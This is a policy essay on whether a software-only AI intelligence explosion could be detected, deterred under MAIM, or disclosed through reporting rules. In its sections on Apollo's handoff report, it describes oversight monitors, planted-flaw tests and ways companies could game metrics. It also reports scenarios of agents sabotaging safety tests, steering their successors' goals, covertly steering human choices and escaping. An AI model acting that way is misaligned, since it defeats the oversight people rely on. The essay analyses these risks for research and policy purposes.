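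Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a bid by "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. An intelligence recursion is close to a software-only intelligence explosion, although it could also use new chips.

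The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Acting in advance requires much better information than retaliating, because a state has to estimate how close a research project is to superintelligence.

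Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain the standoff. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable to retaliation. In the AI version, neither side would fortify its data centres, and both would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Each would explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses. States would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI inspectors might eventually examine code on site and report only whether a facility was creating a destabilising model. Inspection is the only one of these measures that would make a software loop easier to see, since the others keep projects vulnerable or limit the damage.

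### What deterrence needs

In Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM lacks some and may lack the rest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses a seven-part checklist from deterrence theory and reaches a similar verdict. For a software loop, the most important conditions are these five:

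| Condition | Nuclear attack | Software loop on existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable red line | A launch | Full automation, which a company approaches in small steps |
| Timely detection | The victim can see missiles coming | No purchases or construction to notice |
| Attribution | The attacker is usually clear | A rival has to work out which developer is accelerating |
| Ability to stop the project | Retaliation is very likely to succeed | The chips are exposed, but methods and copies of models may survive |
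| Restraint when nothing is wrong | No launch, so no retaliation | The same chips can serve customers or do research |

Setting a red line is hard even for a state with good information. Like MIRI, Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. At Anthropic in October 2026, for example, progress had roughly doubled in speed, but people still did the most important research, so a rival waiting for full automation would have had no grounds to act. A rival that treated 26% automation as intolerable would have had to explain why 20% was acceptable.

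Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. They are right about deterrence in general. An ambiguous threshold can deter when the act is visible, and everyone would notice if the American power grid failed. But a foreign government might not notice if a company raised the automated share of its research from 60% to 90%.

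Hendrycks and Khoja say that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible, which seems correct. But the saboteur has to know whose research is accelerating. Since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, evidence about a data centre may not identify the developer.

A software loop hinders detecting a project more than stopping it, because the loop still has to run on physical chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to hide underground easily. They also argue that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Such a block would hurt a project that was still expanding, but in the short term it would do little to a loop that needed no new chips.

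Better software also reduces what sabotage can achieve. Suppose a developer's algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold before a rival's sabotage disables nine-tenths of its chips. The remaining tenth would provide as much effective compute as the whole fleet did at the start. The developer would have lost a great deal, but it would still know the better methods.

### One ambiguous sign

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has started an intelligence explosion. Its analysts notice a sign, such as a leading developer suddenly moving chips away from its customers. They believe this sign would appear in 60% of cases with an explosion, but also in 20% of cases without one, perhaps because the developer was training a large new product.

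Out of 100 such situations, ten would be real explosions and 90 would not. The sign would appear in six of the ten and in 18 of the 90. The probability of an explosion, given the sign, is therefore:

6 / (6 + 18) = 25%

The alarm is wrong three times out of four. If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 5%, because four of the 76 quiet cases would still be real explosions. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the probability from 25% to 50%, and a third would raise it to 75%. But signs in AI are rarely independent. For example, a large product launch could shift chips, trigger a hiring spree and push up rental prices.

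A government can sabotage a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives an example of each error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turned out to be a national cloud computing service, which could provoke retaliation. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture, and the government would do nothing until China had superintelligence. A software loop makes both errors more likely for a state that judges a rival's progress by its hardware, because ordinary commercial growth involves plenty of construction that looks suspicious, while the loop may not require any.

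Which error a government prefers depends on how much it fears each. Let *H* be the harm from letting a real explosion continue, divided by the harm from an unnecessary attack, and let *p* be the probability that the explosion is real. If sabotage would certainly work and would do no other harm in a real case, attacking is better on average when:

p × H > 1 − p

At a 25% probability of an explosion, the government should attack if a missed explosion is more than three times as bad as a mistaken attack. If it thinks a missed explosion is 20 times as bad, it should attack at any probability above about 4.8%. The probability is still 5% when the sign does not appear, so this government would attack whether or not its analysts saw the sign. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, because a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war, it should wait even after the first sign.

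This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, which depends on states feeling threatened enough to attack a dangerous project but calm enough to leave a harmless one alone. The AI Frontiers essay describes how each side could be tempted to attack first, for fear that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, states would have the same fears and fewer agreed ways to calm them. That is a reasonable defence of discussing red lines and allowing inspections, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do at 25%.

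### What spies could see

The best answer to the visibility problem is that states can use espionage as well as satellites and power data. Hendrycks and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to learn what happens inside a rival's AI companies, where the evidence of a software loop would be. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most of these companies "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states can obtain their information. If they are right, a foreign government might know more about an American company's research than American regulators do.

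Good espionage would change the calculation above mainly by reducing false alarms. Suppose spies could obtain a company's own measurements of its research, and that these looked alarming in 60% of real explosions but only 2% of other cases. One alarming report would then raise the probability of an explosion from 10% to 77%, far more than any sign visible from outside would.

But the measurements have to exist, and someone has to interpret them, which was slow and difficult for METR even with Anthropic's help. Spies would usually have only fragments of this material and no chance to ask the researchers what it meant. A state hoping to avoid sabotage might also plant false documents that understate its progress.

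Some evidence suggests that intelligence agencies can miss advances in software. According to the AI Frontiers essay, senior American officials were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose developers credited it partly to better algorithms. This was only one model, and a much smaller advance than an intelligence explosion, but satellite images of data centres would not have revealed this kind of progress.

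Espionage may also favor China. The essay argues that Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because China's government has fewer limits on domestic surveillance and close ties to its leading firms. Chinese developers partly make up for this by releasing many of their models openly, but they could stop. If the American government could see less, it would have to act on weaker evidence, and Chinese leaders would know that.

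Another problem is that the same access lets a spy steal what he sees. A pro-MAIM comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That might reassure the country that is behind, but the country that is ahead would be more likely to see theft as a hostile act and tighten its security.

MAIM therefore conflicts with much other advice on AI safety. Clymer and colleagues want companies to protect models from theft before AI can improve itself quickly. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, lists a policy option for supporters of MAIM of avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want stronger security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Defences that stopped criminals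 but still let Chinese intelligence observe would be hard to build, and a company that had just begun to pull ahead would have more reason than ever to keep everyone out.

### How much time a rival would have

Even accurate intelligence about a rival's AI program is useless for sabotage if it arrives too late. Hendrycks has written that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". MIRI quotes this claim and disputes it, arguing that full automation is about the latest point at which a rival could respond, with very little room for error. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the start of a recursion.

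Even a few months may be too little time to deter a rival by threatening sabotage. Forethought gave about a 40% chance to a four-month explosion. If a foreign agency took 11 weeks to measure the acceleration, as METR did with an invitation, its leaders would have about six weeks left to believe the result, issue a warning and act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating gradually to give the rival a chance to back down, but that would use up much of the remaining time.

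Delaney describes a middle range of speeds for the intelligence explosion at which deterrence could work. A faster explosion would catch China unprepared, while a slower one would never give the United States a decisive lead, so China would have no reason to attack. He thinks an explosion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice, and he expects fairly steady progress to continue. His argument is more convincing if the explosion takes closer to years than months.

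Hendrycks and Khoja say that if full automation turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspections could help states enforce an earlier red line. MIRI objects that this is circular, because MAIM's supporters want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it can't see without inspections. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than the suspected project, which would be more like blackmail.

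MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because a rival can monitor both. This would be much better than a line nobody can see. But by 2026 the leading companies already had enormous numbers of these chips, and a software loop could run on them. To prevent one, the line would have to cover chips that companies already owned, so a state would be threatening to attack something its rival had already built and relied on.

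### Whether the threat would change anyone's plans

Some critics doubt that MAIM would deter a country even if everyone could see its project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that giving up an AI programme is about as bad for a country as having it sabotaged. The country loses the programme either way, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

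Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would tie its threat to particularly risky activities, such as a recursion, and let slower development continue. This answers the RAND objection quite well, because the threatened country then has something to lose by starting those activities. But the scheme then depends on a rival distinguishing full automation from heavy use of AI assistants, which is the distinction it is least able to make from outside.

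MIRI adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In the war games its essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI programmes, but both kept advancing at a slower pace. To threaten more than delay, a state would have to attack targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war. MIRI admits that a few games are a limited sample. Hendrycks and Khoja consider delay useful in itself. A country that has to protect its project has less to spend on research, they argue, and one that fortifies it despite warnings has revealed its intentions.

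Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China will respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The result depends heavily on China recognising the danger. If China were half as likely to do so because the explosion was hard to see, the result would fall to about 13%. These are one person's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another.

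Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that a nuclear power would readily attack another over research that looks harmless, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and sabotage may not work. They think war would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Visibility could therefore provoke an attack, a risk that advocates of transparency sometimes overlook. However, states cannot use the threat of attack to deter an intelligence explosion they cannot see.

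*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better algorithms will probably make any such regime temporary. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay concedes that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but doesn't think this matters while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centres. The commenter expects that states will eventually have to deal with the problem.

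Researchers at RAND have since proposed other ways to maintain stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. If an explosion might be invisible, resilience has one clear advantage, which is that a country can prepare for a rival's breakthrough without knowing when it will happen. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on both sides staying vulnerable.

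### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to take more modest steps. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the dialogue lapsed under President Trump. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

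After a summit in late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI". Both statements covered risks, benefits and incidents in general terms, and neither mentioned automated research. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the countries had not specified when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information they would share.

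Reports in November added only a few details about the US-China alert channel. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

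An intelligence explosion could easily fall outside both arrangements. Tests before release would miss models that a company used only for its own research, and a company whose research became ten times faster without anything going wrong would have no incident to report. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect warnings about visible harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic damage. His colleague Melanie Sisson comes closest to including automated research, because one of her two categories is accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. That category would cover a model that escaped while designing its successor, but not a model that designed its successor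 as intended.

The channel could still make a mistaken attack less likely. A government that saw an ambiguous sign could ask about it before acting, and a plausible answer might lower its estimate of the probability from 25% to a less alarming level. The answer would be much more credible if inspectors could check it, since a country running a secret project would also deny having one. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. American officials could not warn Beijing about an acceleration or explain it if the company had not told them.

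## Proposals and laws for disclosing research automation

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how much of their research AI does, but they choose what to count and when to publish. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting anywhere in the industry on what share of research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far model improvements come from AI's own ideas.

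### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts research work into six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, "AI collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4, "AI leads" by doing most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

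Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The rise may be so steep partly because a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, so that a modest improvement in Claude moved much of it to AL4 at once. Anthropic says in its September post on the index that it used its own models to rate the work. The ratings are easy to repeat often, but outsiders can't check them, and a model that overestimated its own independence would inflate the figure.

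OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside frontier companies. Fortune (2026) calls the post unusually granular. In the post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

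OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity and success, including how often agents succeed at each type of task. About 70% of its researchers use four or more AI agents, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

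These figures can't show which company has automated more, because they measure different things. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, classified by how closely people direct it. OpenAI's 5.7 is the ratio of agents' working time to people's, so it rises whenever the company runs more agents, regardless of what they achieve. It implies that agents supply 85% of all working time (5.7 ÷ 6.7), but OpenAI would still score zero on Anthropic's measure of AI-led work if people closely directed everything the agents did.

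Idle time could distort the comparison further. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If OpenAI's agents waited as much and its count included that time, 5.7 workdays would contain only about 1.1 days of work. A single project can also inflate the ratio. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. That comes to 110,000 eight-hour workdays, or 110 for every person in a research organisation of 1,000.

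The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of speed. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and more than 90% by November. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because people use AI to produce a lot of low-value code cheaply. A reader of the blog objected in a comment that measuring AI's share of the work ignores how AI changes the work a company does. The same objection applies to Anthropic's index. A company might run a thousand cheap experiments that it would never have paid people to run, and AI's share would rise without the old work getting any faster.

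### What Apollo means by handoff

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean a company gradually delegating all its AI research and development, including decisions about safety and release, to its internal AI agents. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work. Their report divides the process into three parts.

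| Part | What AI agents take over | Position in November 2026, according to Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing code, preparing data, scoring a model's answers during training | Nearly complete |
| Review | Monitoring other agents and checking their work | Mostly done by AI |
| Decision-making | Choosing questions and experiments, authorising major steps | Least advanced, with people still setting the broad direction |

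The summary of Apollo's report links the 26% figure to handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. This overstates what is handed off, because people still approve the work at AL4 and, according to the body of the report, still make the major decisions.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of roughly 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, at most one in a million. Most agent work is routine, so a well-chosen 50 could include the worst cases, but that depends on how well the automated filters choose.

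Apollo expects companies to keep handing work to AI agents because the steps people still do eventually limit how fast everything else can move. The danger, described in Apollo's 2025 loss-of-control scenario, is that misaligned agents influence the goals of their successors. They could also sabotage the tests meant to catch this.

### The measures Apollo proposes

To test its review process, a company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a backdoor in a code change, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but it knows of no published test of the human reviewers.

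A company would also report how long it takes to flag a problem, start a human review and fix it. In one incident at OpenAI, monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Faster monitors would have saved little of that time. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could still review only 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could probably review flags faster in an emergency, but a growing backlog could show a government that reviewers were overwhelmed.

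For decisions about research, Apollo wants companies to disclose the automation level of each type of task, because a company-wide share can hide a closed loop. Suppose a company has 20 equal lines of research, and AI leads every task in one of them and 22% of the work in the other 19. The company-wide share would be only about 26%. Apollo would require the company to flag the automated line separately.

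The company would also disclose how much compute its agents may allocate to experiments without human approval, and whether they can start training runs or use the company's evaluation suites. The compute figure is the most useful of Apollo's measures for detecting a software loop on fixed hardware. It would rise as soon as the company moved existing chips to experiments that agents control, a change that outsiders could not detect by tracking chip purchases.

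Lastly, the company would list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run or weakening the oversight of agents, and report any that an agent made. It would also test whether people reject flawed proposals planted among the agents' recommendations. In an Anthropic trial, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it without the agent, but it suggests that human approval alone is weak evidence of human judgement.

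### Gaming, cost and what the measures would miss

| Measure | How a company could game it | Main cost | Would it show acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws missed | Plant obvious flaws, or warn the reviewers | Reviewers' time, and the need to remove every planted flaw | No |
| Time to review and fix | Flag fewer problems, or let AI close the flags | Low if the logs are complete | No |
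| Automation level by task | Give a person one token step in each line of research | Sorting and rating the work | Only a possible cause |
| Compute that agents control | Have someone approve every request unread | Low, since the company already has to schedule its chips | Only a possible cause |
| Decisions reserved for people | Write a short or vague list | Low | No |
| Flawed proposals rejected | Plant obviously bad proposals | Senior staff's time | No |

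Apollo anticipates some of this. For example, it wants companies to report separately the flags that AI resolves without human review. It also warns that controlled tests probably overstate how well detection works in practice, because people and models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

The miss rate may barely rise when human review is lost. Suppose AI monitors cover 95% of agent activity and catch 90% of the flaws in it, so they miss 14.5% of all flaws. The overall miss rate is then about 13% if people catch a tenth of the missed flaws, and 14.5% if they catch none. Companies should therefore report the human layer separately, since that is the layer Apollo most wants to measure. Small tests can also understate the miss rate. If a company plants 300 flaws and catches them all, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% miss rate would produce that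 result one time in 20.

Apollo designed the measures to show loss of oversight, and none of them shows how fast research is going. A company could report the same automation levels, agent compute and miss rate all year while its research became three times faster because its agents had better ideas. Careful reviewers and a long list of reserved decisions might also make it look very safe. A regulator worried about a software explosion would need at least one measure of speed as well, such as how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score is falling, which is one of Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics. A record of which improvements came from AI's own ideas, which Sarma and colleagues identify as missing, would help show whether AI was causing the speed-up.

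### Who would receive the reports

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to set up a task force that would quickly write the first version of the standard. Companies could then report confidentially to the government, publish the information in documents that state laws already require, or both. Independent assessors, government assessors, or both would check the reports.

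The proposal asks for timely disclosure, and even a quarterly report could be badly out of date before the next one arrived. The share of work that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold in six months, or about fivefold every three months if growth was steady. CAISSI could ask for immediate notice of large changes, for instance when the compute that agents control has doubled since the last report.

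### Duties already in law

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring reports on research automation. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, every quarter by default. But a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, and it doesn't have to report how much of its research is done by AI unless its own assessment treats that as relevant.

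New York's RAISE Act requires safety protocols, and developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the AI Office. A report on one model contains little information about how a company organises its research. Pistillo and colleagues find that laws and proposals largely do not require specific information about handoff or involve outsiders in assessing it.

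Audits could make company reports more reliable. Illinois's law requires them from 2028, but frontier companies expect to finish handing research over to AI in 2027 or 2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On those schedules, the first audit might examine a company whose research no longer involved people. In September 2026, California's governor approved SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations. On 16 November, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels similar to Anthropic's. This is the most direct official proposal so far, but the legislature would still have to adopt it.

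Anthropic has also disclosed information in a filing for its planned share sale. On 2 November 2026, it told investors that it may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This statement carries more weight than a blog post because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a filing. But the duty to disclose exists to protect investors, and a company that doesn't sell shares to the public may never have to make such a filing.

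### Bills in Congress

Apollo names several federal bills that could use or require information about automated research.

| Bill | Introduced | Relevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate, 29 September 2025 | An Energy Department programme that would test advanced AI and recommend containment protocols |
| FRONTIER Act | House, 23 July 2026 | Safety frameworks, independent verification and emergency powers for the Secretary of Commerce |
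| AI Kill Switch Act | House, 23 July 2026 | Emergency powers for the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Representative George Whitesides's bill | Announced 29 August 2026 | Monitoring of self-improving AI systems |

Apollo's November report cites these as bills, not laws. The Whitesides bill is the most directly relevant, since its stated aim is to monitor self-improving AI. Emergency powers would do little against a software explosion if the responsible secretary didn't know research had accelerated. If Congress also replaced the state laws, as one House proposal would, and the federal rules didn't cover internal use, companies could have fewer duties to report on it than they do now.

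### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a California executive order and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed on 29 September, as signs of interest in embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it gives evaluators no legal right to enter a company.

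Little had visibly begun by early November. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the closest precedent, though Anthropic did not count it towards its commitment. Apollo concludes from the redactions and the cancelled check on safety compute that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

A permanent evaluator could run checks that a visiting assessor cannot, such as planting flaws without warning the reviewers or testing whether people read the requests they approve. But an evaluator who sees research accelerating and is allowed to tell only the company adds nothing to public oversight. The terms of access would have to let evaluators report to a government without the company's permission, and protect them from losing their position if they did.

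### The case against disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic has argued that details could give rivals a roadmap, and that argument applies to automation levels for each task. Even without details, if a company reported that AI was running an entire line of research by itself, competitors would know that this was possible and might put more money into doing the same. Disclosure could then speed up the process it was supposed to help control.

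Disclosure could also create security risks. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. A public list of what agents may do without approval would help an attacker choose a target. Detailed results from planted-flaw tests would show which flaws get through, and a misaligned model might learn from them if the reports ended up in its training data.

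Confidential reporting would address most of these objections. A company could publish its overall automation share, its review times and its list of reserved decisions, none of which would teach a competitor much about research methods. It could give the task-level data, detailed test results and efficiency measurements only to the government. But a government archive of every leading company's research data would be an obvious target for foreign spies, so officials would need excellent security. The public would also have to trust officials' interpretation of evidence it couldn't see, which makes independent checks more important.

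These duties are easier to defend because they would fall on only a few very large companies, which already collect much of the data. Planted-flaw tests would be the main exception. If 300 planted flaws all reached human reviewers who could handle 50 cases a week, the test would take six weeks of their time. The company could hire more reviewers, and if it couldn't spare any for a test, it would probably have too few to handle a real incident.

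Waiting until acceleration is obvious could make the work harder. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, that faster AI progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. Senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft support Chan and colleagues' call for standardised reports. But the researchers signed the paper in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on it, according to InfoCom.

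## Why the loop may stay slow or visible

New reporting duties would matter less if a software loop had to be slow, or if outsiders would notice it anyway. Sceptics have given reasons to expect each, but something that slows the loop may not make it visible. For example, a shortage of chips could hold back a company's research without outsiders learning how far it had got.

### The compute bottleneck

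AI research needs people or machines to think of ideas, and it needs chips to test them. If thinking can't replace testing, a company that automates its researchers on fixed hardware will soon have far more ideas than it can try. Economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Call research compute K, research labour L and research output F. Then:

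F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. The formula then simplifies to:

F = 2KL / (K + L)

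With one unit of each input, output is 1. Raising labour to 9 units gives 1.8, and raising it to 99 gives 1.98. Unlimited labour on fixed compute therefore only doubles research output. The result depends heavily on σ, as the table shows for equal weights:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
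| 2.58 | About 35 | No limit |

People usually argue about whether σ is below 1, because output then has a ceiling. The height of that ceiling matters just as much for oversight. At σ = 0.8, compute is still a bottleneck, but a company with 100 times the labour would do research five times as fast, which is too fast for most of the laws and inspections discussed so far.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for a software-only explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the growth model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances. They consider it fairly implausible that improvements get easier to find, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion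 without AI.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If compute and labor are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

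The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that a nearly full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Over the same period, wages fell as a share of spending. In the first version, companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper, which suggests they could easily substitute it for labor. In the second, they kept paying for experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without them. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second version's estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

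The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption gives every company the same number of full-scale experiments every year, even though the second version is about how that number affects research. It also means that they calculated the second regression's outcome from the training compute they used as a control, so the very close fit is little evidence for the second version.

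The assumed ratio may be badly wrong too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The error would not bias σ if it were constant, but it would if the ratio changed as companies grew.

The first estimate is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to below 1 (0.89). Also, if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the first version relies less on the assumed ratio. Neither estimate should change anyone's view much.

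Companies could produce much better evidence by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Even if experiments are essential, the bottleneck could loosen. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could test more ideas. Whitfill and Wu assume in their second version that this doesn't help, because better algorithms raise the effective size of the frontier model and of the experiments equally. The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier model. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a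 thousand times as many. The conditions for an explosion change if AI researchers keep getting better at this kind of prediction.

Outsiders would learn little from a compute bottleneck, since extra chip orders look like ordinary growth. The company might instead divert chips from serving customers, who could notice slower service or tighter usage limits without knowing why.

### The need for practice in the real world

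A developer with enough compute might still lack the right problems for its AI to work on. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most practice has to come from contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. On this view, AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without becoming generally capable.

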